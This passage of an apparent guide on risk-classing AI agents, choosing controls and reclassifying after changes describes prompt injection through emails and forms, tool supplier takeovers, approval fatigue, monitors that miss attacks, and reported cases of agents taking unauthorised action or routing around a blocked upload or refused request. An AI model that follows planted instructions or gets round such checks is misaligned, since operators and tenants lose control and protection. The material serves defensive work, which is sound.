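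The closest evidence is about single actions. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people independently judged whether an agent had acted safely. Their judgements matched 89% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is fairly good, though *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether an organisation may use a system. Classifying a whole agent is presumably harder, because the assessor has to imagine what it might do instead of reading what it did.

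Software security has a longer record of rating severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users of the system to score common types of flaw, and they disagreed on several of the questions. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings.

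The disagreement had more to do with the questions than with the raters' experience. One of the hardest questions was whether a flaw in one component can affect others beyond its own security boundary. An assessor has to make a similar judgment about an agent's reach, which is a reason to work from an inventory rather than from memory. Still, 80% of the users found CVSS useful, even though 85% thought it inconsistent.

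Giving raters more time may not bring their ratings much closer together. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) had people rate the hazards of leisure activities, including travel. The ratings varied widely, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt attributed this to differences in people's beliefs and views of the world, which a clearer rating form is unlikely to remove.

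### Whether scores predict incidents

There is no published evidence that agents in a higher class cause more incidents, or worse ones, than agents in a lower class. Khoo and colleagues leave testing their risks and controls to future work, and the TrustX scores are only illustrations. Testing this would require many classified agents and an accurate record of what each one later did wrong.

Software flaws are again the nearest comparison, because researchers can check which ones attackers went on to use. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of about 132,000 severity scores that found no clear link between a flaw's severity and how likely attackers were to exploit it. An organisation therefore can't use a severity rating to guess which incident will happen first. This doesn't make the scores wrong, because they were never meant to measure likelihood.

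A score built from records of past attacks can do better. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. According to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), its 2021 version scored 0.838 on a standard test of ranking, which means it would rank a flaw that attackers later exploited above one that they didn't about 84% of the time.

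*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for 1,226 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Fewer than 20% had received an EPSS score above 50% before being added to the official list of exploited flaws, and more than a fifth had no score by then. Low scores don't necessarily mean poor forecasts, because attackers exploit few flaws in any given month and even a good forecast will rarely go above 50%. But anyone who waited for a score above 50% would not have acted on most of these flaws before they were listed.

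Nobody can build a score like EPSS for agents yet, because there is no comparable public list of agents and their incidents. An organisation with a few dozen agents can start its own records by having two people classify each agent separately, keeping both answers, and logging every incident, including minor ones involving agents rated low. If the organisation investigates only the agents it rated high, it will find most of its incidents there and may wrongly conclude that the classes work.

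## Choosing controls and evidence for each class

The letting agency's assistant is in the high class because it could file a reported gas leak as a routine repair. The rating protects people only if the agency acts on it by choosing controls, such as a limit on which websites the assistant can open, and gathering assurance, the evidence that the controls work. Makers of aircraft software and medical devices already have to produce more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

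### Evidence for aircraft software

Companies that write software for airliners usually follow a standard called DO-178C to satisfy regulators. Safety engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have, and this puts the software in one of five levels. The level determines how many objectives the company must meet, such as showing that its tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, the person who checks a piece of work can't be the person who produced it. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*, a guide from an engineering software company, gives these figures:

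| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Several injuries, possibly deaths | 69 | 18 |
| C | Discomfort or minor injuries, and more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor inconvenience, such as a new flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts three more independent checks at each level from A to D, but its totals are the same.

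The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C, where 36 more apply. Level A, for the most dangerous software, has only nine more objectives than level C but six times as many independent checks. The work is therefore much the same at levels A and C, but other people check far more of it at level A.

These people don't have to come from another company. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another tool supplier, explains that a colleague, or sometimes an automated tool, can do the checking. The aim is to stop one misunderstanding from getting into both the software and its tests. The employee who set up the letting agency's assistant might think only of burst pipes when writing the emergency instructions and tests. The assistant would pass those tests, but a colleague who answers the phones would probably test it with a gas leak too.

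Operators of agents can copy this scale more easily than the objectives. Aircraft software companies trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, which nobody can do for a language model's reply. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) notes that companies no longer have to supply source code or detailed designs for level D software, which makes it easier to use ready-made products. Most operators of agents also use a ready-made model that they can't look inside, but often for work where a failure could do more harm than a changed flight plan, so they have to rely on tests of the whole system and on barriers outside the model.

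### Security tests for medical devices

The FDA's February 2026 guidance describes the security testing the agency expects. The manufacturer has to analyse where the system's boundary lies and justify any assumptions about that boundary. It also has to test whether each control stops the threats the manufacturer identified, and whether an attacker could get through by sending malformed data or combining several small weaknesses.

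The FDA also recommends penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The report should cover:

- the testers' expertise and their independence from the developers
- what they tested
- how long they spent
- the methods they used
- what they found

If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants that firm's original report. The manufacturer must explain any finding it decides not to fix. After the device goes on sale, the FDA expects more tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year.

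Security tests need extra care because attackers look for faults. A fault that rarely appears in normal use may be acceptable as an ordinary bug, but an attacker who learns to trigger it can do so continuously.

The details in the report, such as who ran the test and for how long, matter just as much for an agent. A reader who sees only "no problems found" can't tell whether the employee who installed the assistant spent two hours on the test or a specialist spent two weeks.

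Stanford's guide also adds requirements at each risk level. Low-risk systems need a completed checklist. Moderate-risk systems also need regular monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to pass problems to a person. High-risk systems need all of this plus human oversight, a yearly review and a tested kill switch. The guide gives much less detail on how to show that the oversight or monitoring works.

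A small organisation could combine these approaches like this, with each class also meeting the requirements of the classes below it:

| Class | Controls | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No unnecessary tools, and a separate account for the agent | The inventory and a written reason for the class | The person who set the agent up |
| Moderate | Narrow credentials, a list of permitted sites, and logs | A record of attempts to get past each control, and a trial on old tasks | A colleague who didn't set it up |
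| High | A second barrier, approval of irreversible actions, and a way to shut the agent down | A penetration test report, a shutdown drill, and repeat tests at least once a year | Somebody who neither built the agent nor gains from its launch, from outside if necessary |

For the letting agency, the last row probably means paying an outside tester for a few days. If that costs more than the assistant saves, the agency should give the assistant less to do.

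### Limiting what the agent can reach

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will replace it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026.

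The NCSC advises operators not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. Instructions in the prompt aren't enough either. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that a long task can produce more text than the model can take in, so the harness compresses the earlier part and may drop an important rule. The operator may need to repeat such rules, and should back them up with controls that don't depend on the model reading them.

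Removing a tool is the simplest of these controls, and it prevents attacks and mistakes that need the tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further and suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all. Removal fails when another tool, such as the code-running environment, can do the same thing. The evidence should include the list of tools that the harness actually gives the model, and a failed attempt to do the removed tool's job another way.

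Read-only credentials stop an agent from changing or deleting records, but not from leaking them. The account itself must lack write permission, because labeling the tool read-only or instructing the agent not to write doesn't remove that permission. A tester can check this by logging in to the database directly with the agent's credentials, bypassing the harness, and trying to change a record, which the database should refuse. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly. A separate program can add the credentials to each request so that the agent never sees them.

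Limiting an agent to a list of permitted sites reduces the hostile text that reaches it and the places it can send data. The NCSC advises blocking all connections by default where possible and allowing only the necessary ones. According to *Cyber roundup*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the AI Security Institute had not restricted its agents' access to the open internet in the test where they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

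These lists fail when a permitted site lets visitors publish things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it, but a list of permitted sites might have let it through, because programmers need to download code from such sites. The tester should therefore try to upload something to every listed site, as well as trying to reach unlisted ones.

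A sandbox limits the damage from a faulty or hostile program. The NCSC wants agents to work in one at all times, with several layers of isolation. For the riskiest work, it prefers a disconnected environment that already contains the tools and information the agent needs. Sandboxes can fail through shared services and unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They can also fail because people get tired of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. An employee in a hurry may give the agent access to the whole network. A reviewer should therefore read the test results and compare the current settings with the ones the tester attacked.

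### Splitting one agent into two

The letting agency could split its assistant into two agents, so that the one reading strangers' messages can't open tenants' files. The first agent would read the inbox and fill in a form with the property number, the type of request and a preferred date. The second would read the form, look up the tenant and book the repair. A stranger's hidden instruction would reach only the first agent, which has no private data and can't send anything.

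This works only if the form is limited to fixed choices. If it has a box for "other details", the first agent can copy the hidden instruction into the box and the second may follow it. With fixed choices, an attacker can still get the first agent to choose a wrong one, such as "cancel repair", but can't ask for somebody's bank details. A tester should plant instructions in emails and inspect everything that passes from one agent to the other.

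The drawback is that tenants' problems don't always fit a form. Du and colleagues compared their own defence with thirteen others, including two that separate agents in a similar way, and found that the more secure ones often blocked a lot of legitimate work. The agency might accept this for bank details but not for repairs, where a tenant could use the "other" box to report a smell of gas. Staff could read that box themselves, as long as the second agent never does.

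Limits on totals address actions that are each permitted but cause harm when repeated. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for every restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. A program outside the model can count restarts, emails or payments and stop the agent when it reaches a limit. This also reduces the damage from mistakes. If the agency's email server holds all rent demands after the first 20 each day until somebody checks them, an agent that misreads a column can't send incorrect demands to 400 tenants. The limit fails if it applies separately to each session and the agent can start new ones, so the tester should try to exceed it by starting new sessions.

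### How closely people check an agent's requests

Requiring a person to approve actions can stop both a hijacked agent and a mistaken one. Stanford recommends it for external communications, spending, publishing, deletions, changes to permissions or official records, and software deployment. At the letting agency, someone would have to approve 1,000 emails a week for external communications alone.

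Several studies from 2026 suggest that people who face that many requests stop reading them. Most of these studies are about programmers whose agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, so they seem to pay more attention to one substantial question than to many small ones.

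Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. At one point, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

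Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the automated check, so the testers would have added almost nothing to it. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was about to make this check the default in its product, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they might have been less careful than they would be at work. The dangerous commands were recognisable from their text, which favours a machine that reads every word. The experiment didn't test cases where only a person would know that something was wrong, such as an email to a tenant who moved out last week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in active use.

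Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. An improvement in the agents' work, or in how easy it was to check, doesn't seem to justify this growing trust, because the change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, and the typical size of the submissions stayed the same. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

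People who carefully check one part of an agent's work may not check the rest. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Programmers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve. Whatever the reason, telling staff about incidents may not be enough to make them check.

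Sometimes people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what would happen. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever is in that file.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a programmer described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Someone who refuses to allow the letting agency's assistant to email a file should therefore be able to stop the whole task, not just that email.

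Approval is still useful when reviewers have few requests and enough information. ICAEW reports that the AI Security Institute said human review and good security practice helped limit the damage in its incident. The letting agency could require approval only when an email has an attachment or goes to an address the agency has never used. The request should show the recipient, the tenant's name and the attachment itself, so staff can see a mismatch.

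The agency can also measure whether approval works by copying Anthropic's method. Once a month, a manager could add a test request to send one tenant's file to another tenant, with the sending tool turned off for that request. Twelve tests a year won't give a precise error rate, but if staff approve eight of them, the agency shouldn't count approval as a control.

### Logs and shutdown

Logs can help staff stop harm sooner and find out whom it affected, though they don't prevent it. The NCSC recommends keeping a record of what the agent read and did, along with separate records of its network traffic and use of accounts. Staff should be able to examine these records in near real time and afterwards. Logs fail if nobody looks at them or if the agent can edit them. A good test is to ask somebody who wasn't involved to work out from the logs alone what the agent did on a given day, and why.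 The tester should also try to delete an entry using the agent's credentials.

The NCSC says operators should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because helper agents may still be running and emails may be waiting to go out. The operator may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Shutdown can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as when the only person with the password is on holiday. The NCSC suggests that organisations might at first run agents only in office hours, when more people are watching.

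The evidence for a shutdown control comes from a drill. Somebody orders the shutdown without warning, and the agency records how long the assistant takes to stop and how many emails it sends after the order. The drill should continue for an hour or two after the assistant stops, because stopping it creates a risk of its own. Tenants will keep writing to the same address, and if nobody takes over the inbox, a report of a gas leak will go unread.

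### Whether a control should lower the class

If the letting agency has put all these controls in place and tested them, its manager might reasonably ask whether the assistant still belongs in the high class.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, allows software to be put in a lower safety class if safeguards outside it reduce the risk. Software is in class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B if it could lead only to a less serious injury, and class A if it could cause no injury or no unacceptable risk. The assessor assumes that the software will fail, then considers the outside safeguards. For example, if a drug pump's software could run the motor too fast, but a mechanical valve keeps the flow at a safe rate whatever the motor does, the software can go in a lower class. The safeguard can also be a separate software system or a medical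 procedure, but not a check inside the same software.

There is a good case for also letting controls lower an agent's class. If controls never affect the class, an operator who builds a strong barrier has to produce as much evidence as one who builds nothing, and so has less reason to build it. Lowering the class of well-protected agents also lets reviewers concentrate on the others.

The case is much weaker when the safeguard is a model. A message that fools a pump's controller can't fool a mechanical valve, but a second model often processes the same text as the first and may fall for the same trick. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack its automated check, then used the findings to strengthen it. The check still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard to catch, so the check should miss fewer in ordinary use. But a determined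 attacker would also choose attacks that are hard to catch, and could keep trying.

Safeguards that people can switch off are also a poor basis for a lower class. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about commands. An assessor who lowered the agent's class because a person approves each command would have been wrong about many of those sessions and would not have been notified.

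Lowering a system's class can also remove the requirement for the evidence that would justify the change. If the agency moves its assistant to the moderate class because of the controls on it, the agency no longer needs the penetration test that would show whether those controls work.

Aviation faces a similar problem, and a company that uses an automated tool in place of a check people would otherwise do must show that the tool is reliable. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* explains that the requirements get stricter at levels A and B if the company also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other checks. The company relies on several checks to catch errors, so if it removes one, the tool that replaces it must be more dependable.

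Agents could have a similar rule. A control should lower the class only if it works outside the model and the harness, neither the agent nor its everyday users can turn it off, and the operator keeps testing it to the standard of the original, higher class. A firewall that blocks every outside connection could qualify. Approval by staff and automated checks by another model wouldn't, though both are still worth having. Removing a tool or restricting an account's permissions, by contrast, changes what the agent can reach, so the operator can classify the reduced system after checking that the old access is gone.

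Whichever rule an organisation chooses, it should record the inherent risk, before it counts any controls, separately from the residual risk that remains after them. The inherent risk should decide the class, except where a control meets the strict test above. The residual risk should help decide whether to run the agent at all. The letting agency's record might look like this, with rough guesses for how often each harm would happen:

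| What happens | Inherent risk | Control | Residual risk | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out bank details | Moderate harm, about once a year | Two agents joined by a strict form | Moderate harm, less than once in 10 years | The form accepting only fixed choices |
| The assistant demands the wrong rent from 400 tenants | Moderate harm, about once a year | The email server holds demands after the first 20 each day | Low harm, about once a year | Staff checking the demands it holds |
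| The assistant files a gas leak as a routine repair | High harm, about once in 10 years | A simple program forwards any email containing words such as "gas" or "smell" to the duty phone | High harm, perhaps once in 50 years | Tenants using those words, and somebody answering at night |

The assistant stays in the high class because of the gas leak. The program that forwards emails is outside the model and easy to test, but it might miss an email that says only that the boiler makes everyone feel dizzy. If the agency considers saving money by doing without the duty phone at weekends, the last column shows staff that this would bring back the most serious risk on the list.

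## Reclassifying when tools, models or permissions change

The letting agency has classified its assistant as high risk and tested the controls. Six weeks later, the supplier offers a better model, a manager wants the assistant to book contractors, and somebody asks whether staff can stop approving attachments. The agency has to decide which of these changes require it to classify the assistant again.

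Regulators of cloud services, nuclear plants and medical devices have procedures for sorting changes, and an operator can adapt them to agents. The following rule is one such adaptation. It isn't an existing standard, and no regulator has endorsed it.

### A rule for sorting changes

The person proposing a change compares the changed agent with the baseline, the version that last went through a full classification, and answers these questions in order:

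1. Could the change cause a type of harm that isn't among the scenarios in that classification? If so, it needs a full review.
2. Does it remove or weaken a control that the classification relies on? If so, it also needs a full review.
3. Could it make a harm already on the list more likely or more severe? If so, it needs a targeted review.
4. If none of these applies, the operator records the change and goes ahead.

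In a full review, the operator repeats the inventory, scenarios, rating and choice of controls before making the change. In a targeted review, it updates the inventory and retests only the scenarios the change affects. The operator treats an answer of "don't know" as a yes.

The table applies the rule to ten common changes.

| Change | Suggested review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Targeted, or full if the model is much more capable | The new model may obey hostile text more readily or find unintended uses for its tools |
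| New read-only tool | Targeted, or full if it adds the agent's first private data, untrusted content or outbound path | It may complete the lethal trifecta |
| First write tool | Full | The agent can now cause harms that were impossible before |
| Move from permitted sites to the open web | Full | Anybody who publishes a page can now reach the agent, and data can go anywhere |
| Wider credentials | Targeted, or full if they allow new kinds of action or data | The same tool can now reach more records |
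| Lasting memory | Full if the agent reads strangers' text, otherwise targeted | A planted instruction can take effect in a later session |
| Removal of an approval step | Full | The residual risk was lower because of that step |
| A second agent | Full | It brings its own tools, data and permissions |
| Changed tool supplied by someone else | Targeted, with the tool switched off until the review is done | The tool may behave differently under the same name |
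| New group of users | Targeted, or full if they are outsiders or the agent's purpose changes | Different people can misuse it or suffer from its mistakes, and different laws may apply |

Some published advice agrees with parts of this table. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it "tool-set drift" when an agent approved to read a calendar later gains email, files or payments. The agent can then do much more, even though nobody has released new code. The paper recommends a new approval or narrower permissions when an agent gains a tool, a tool's inputs change or an agent starts delegating to another. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest class of any member, so adding one agent classed as high to a medium-class system makes the whole system high.

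*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. This matters when an agency considers removing an approval step, because the records often seem to support removal. If staff have approved the last 500 emails with attachments, for example, the agency may wrongly conclude that the step achieves nothing.

The records also can't show what would have happened without the approval step. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an operator can learn from its logs before it changes an agent. If the agent has been running with few checks, its logs can show which tasks a stricter check would have stopped. Predicting what would happen with fewer checks is much harder, because the log doesn't contain what the agent would have done after a check stopped it. To find out, the agency would need a trial in which the assistant works without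 approval and the sending tool is turned off.

### When a firewall rule amounts to a new tool

FedRAMP treats firewall rule updates as routine changes that need no notice. This is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service because its programmers decided what the software does with each address. Allowing one more address usually lets the software do only what they had planned.

An agent that can reach a website can use whatever it finds there. Suppose the letting agency's assistant can run short programs, and the agency lets it reach the local council's website to look up licensing rules. The site also accepts licence applications and complaints, so the assistant could now file a complaint against a landlord in the agency's name, even though nobody gave it a tool to do this and the inventory still lists the same four connections.

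A newly permitted address should therefore be assessed with the same questions as a new tool. Other firewall changes can stay routine, such as blocking an address, or allowing a known service's new address after checking that the same company runs it.

### New types of harm

The number of components that have changed is a poor measure of risk. A rule that called for a review above some number would be simpler, and people can agree on a count more easily than on what makes a harm new. But the agency's technician might update 40 software packages and move the assistant to a new server, and if the assistant's access stays the same, it can do roughly the same kinds of harm as before. If a colleague then adds one tool that returns deposits from the agency's bank account, a mistake or a hostile email could send a tenant's deposit to a fraudster, which was impossible before.

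The nuclear regulation's question about an accident "of a different type" flags the deposit tool but not most of the packages. The NEI's test for digital equipment can help people agree on the answer. Applied to agents, the test counts a harm as a different type if the assessor would have to write a new scenario rather than revise an old one. Sending a deposit to the wrong account needs a new scenario, while leaking a tenant's phone number only requires revising the scenario for leaking the tenant's bank details.

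Whether a change appears to add a new type of harm depends on the quality of the original scenarios. If the list is too short, harmless changes will look new and the agency will waste some time on them. A vague list is more dangerous, because if one scenario reads "the assistant does something that harms a tenant", no later change will seem to add a new type of harm.

The question also doesn't cover changes that make a familiar harm far more frequent. If hostile emails manipulate a new model ten times as often as the old one, the scenario is still the same, so the rule includes a separate question about likelihood.

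### Ten small changes

Suppose the agency also has a drafting assistant in the low class. At its last classification, it wrote letters from notes that staff typed, and it couldn't open any files or send anything. Over the next year, staff make ten changes:

1. They add some letter templates.
2. They let the assistant read the list of properties.
3. They add each property's repair history, including requests that tenants typed.
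4. They add tenants' names, so that letters can begin properly.
5. They install a newer model.
6. They add rent payments, so that it can write reminders.
7. The payment records start to include bank details for refunds.
8. The assistant starts saving its drafts in a shared folder.
9. Staff start checking routine reminders in batches.
10. The office email program starts sending whatever is in the folder at five o'clock.

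The assistant now has all three parts of the lethal trifecta and belongs in at least the moderate class. A tenant could type an instruction into a repair request, and the assistant could respond by putting a neighbour's bank details in a letter that goes out automatically at five. Each change looks minor next to the previous version. The bank details are one more column in records the assistant could already see, and the last change only means that staff no longer have to click "send".

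Comparing each change with the baseline, as the FDA requires for medical devices, would have caught this. When the assistant was last classified, it had no private data, no text from strangers and no way to send anything, so a reviewer of the tenth change would see that it now had all three. The baseline should change only after a full review. If a targeted review could change it, the agency would soon be comparing each version with the one before it again.

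Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, describes "gradual behavior drift", in which a supplier makes small changes that each raise no alarm but together turn a harmless tool into a malicious one.

Combinations of changes can also do unintended damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about its programming agent in March and April 2026 to three separate changes, which affected how long the model reasoned by default, how much of its earlier reasoning it kept, and how long its replies could be. The limit on replies had passed several weeks of internal tests, but it made the agent's code worse in combination with other changes to the standing instructions. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one measure. The problems affected quality rather than safety, but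 testing one change by itself could miss a safety problem in the same way.

To compare an agent with its baseline, the operator needs a reliable record of the baseline. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' agreement to other systems' policies, suggests a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's name, the list of tools, and settings such as the standing instructions. Changing any of these changes the code. The agency could set the harness to start only if the code matches the approved one. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, so the agency would also need to keep the full inventory and test results from the baseline.

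### Tools and models that changed after approval

A fingerprint based on names can't detect a supplier changing what is behind a name. This happened several times in 2025 and 2026.

The code editor Cursor used to ask users to approve each tool configuration once, and tied that approval only to the configuration's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that an attacker with access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with one that gave the attacker control of the colleague's computer. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking again. Cursor released a fix in July 2025, about two weeks after the researchers reported the flaw. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

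A second case involved a fake tool for sending email through Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. Postmark says that an impostor published the tool in its name and built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Koi Security, which investigated the tool, found that the change took one line of code. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September 2025, and people downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before its removal. A careful review of any earlier version would probably have found nothing wrong with how it handled email. An operator who kept using the reviewed version until somebody had checked the new one would have avoided the theft.

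A model can also change while its name stays the same. In its May 2025 announcement *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google told developers that the version labelled 03-25 now pointed to the newer 05-06 version and that they didn't need to do anything. An operator who had tested the March model and still requested it by its dated name was now using the May model. Google had warned that preview models could change, but some developers had assumed that a date in the name meant a fixed version.

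Most changes to tools are probably innocent. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the Model Context Protocol's public registry, which listed 21,643 tool servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. At least half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they appeared, so even a review from the day of installation could already be out of date.

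The registry doesn't record the tools that each server offers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that suppliers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the tools in the servers' first versions. Pinning the version number helps but doesn't catch every change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real tools for eleven weeks, and seven tools began to give different responses even though their version numbers hadn't changed.

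Chen and colleagues propose storing a tool's responses to a set of test requests and checking them again before the agent uses the tool. In their trial, this reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The check can't detect a tool that gives the usual response while doing something else. The fake Postmark tool could have passed, since its reply to the agent could look the same whether or not it had sent a copy of the email to a stranger. For an email tool, the tester should also check the mail server's records to see who received the test message.

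### Events that should reopen a class

An agent's class can also become wrong even if the agent and its tools stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. In a crash, those tests no longer justify letting it trade on its own. For the letting agency, the equivalent might be a freezing week in which emergency repairs triple.

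Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing released AI systems when a skilled new group of attackers appears, when somebody discovers a new jailbreak, or when better harnesses make an old model more capable. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems, would allow a regulator to suspend a certificate after a serious incident or if the evidence behind it proves wrong. An operator could combine these ideas and reopen an agent's class after any of the following:

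- an incident or near miss, including one at another organisation that uses the same model or tool
- a published attack that works against the agent's model or one of its controls
- a supplier's unannounced update to a tool or model
- the discovery that an earlier test used the wrong settings or missed a connection
- a new law, or a higher risk rating from the model's developer
- a large change in the agent's workload or surroundings

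An agent can sometimes stay on while its risk class is reviewed. If researchers publish an attack that uses PDF files, the agency can stop its assistant from opening attachments that afternoon and do the review the following week. Urgent changes that only reduce the agent's access can go ahead before the review, much as FedRAMP lets companies assess emergency changes afterwards.

The agency should also review actions that the assistant has already queued. Shajari describes a trading order that waits in a queue while new evidence lowers the agent's limit. His system rejects the old order when it is about to take effect, and the agent must get approval under the new limit. The agency could likewise hold any unsent emails with attachments and check them again. Shajari has tested his system only with simulated trades.

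### An advance change plan

An operator can settle some reviews ahead of time with a version of the FDA's predetermined change control plan. The plan for the letting agency's assistant might look like this:

| Permitted change | Tests it must pass | Limits that force a full review |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model from the same supplier | No serious errors in 300 replies to old messages, correct handling of 50 differently worded gas leak reports, and no more successful planted instructions than with the baseline model | The developer gives the model a higher risk rating, or the model comes with tools of its own |
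| A new permitted site | A tester tries to post or upload something from inside the system and fails | The site publishes material from visitors, or the list has grown by ten sites since the baseline |
| A new read-only field from the tenant database | The account still can't change records, and the agent that reads strangers' emails can't see the field | The field contains bank details, health information or text that outsiders wrote |
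| New wording in the standing instructions | The same tests as for a newer model | The new wording removes a safety rule |

Somebody other than the person who wants the change should set the pass marks in advance, and the plan should expire after a year.

The plan also needs a limit on permissions that no test result can raise. In Shajari's system, an agent's permissions can grow or shrink as the evidence changes, but they never exceed a limit that the person responsible has declared. The agency might declare that the assistant will never make payments or approve a tenancy under the plan. A manager who wants to allow either would have to ask for a full review, however well the assistant has tested.

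Tests before release will miss serious errors that are too rare to show up in 300 replies. After its problems in the spring, Anthropic said it would test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more broadly on each model, and would gradually introduce any change that might make the agent less capable. The agency could similarly let a new model answer one tenant in ten for the first fortnight, with staff reading every reply.

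### Whether frequent review is workable

Operators could not keep up if every change needed a full review, because suppliers release models every month or so and tools change even more often. Staff would start to approve changes without reading them, as they do with an agent's requests, or would stop reporting changes at all.

But most tools change less often than the objection suggests. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same public registry for 89 days. Three-quarters of the servers Bharti observed often enough never changed their entry, and only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Kraishan's figure of 51.1% is higher partly because it leaves out servers with only one version, and the servers that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry. An operator with ten typical outside tools might therefore expect about one changed entry a month,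 though a tool can change without its entry changing.

Bharti also found that concentrating on the servers that have changed most in the past doesn't work well. A reviewer who rechecked only 5% of servers, chosen this way, would catch about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends having a program compare fingerprints of the descriptions and alert a reviewer when one changes, and also checking everything regularly. For the letting agency's handful of tools, each full check might take a morning.

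Retesting can also take less work. Zhao and colleagues studied two new safety checks that would each refuse an agent's risky commands and let it try something else. A log of 7,200 earlier runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either check. The researchers then reran only the runs that the checks would have interrupted, starting from saved copies of the agent's computer at that point. They reached the same decisions as a live test would have, with half as many calls to the agent. To use this method, the operator must already have detailed logs and saved copies. Logs that record whether harm occurred, but not when, are much less useful, because nobody can tell whether a new check would have stopped the agent in time.

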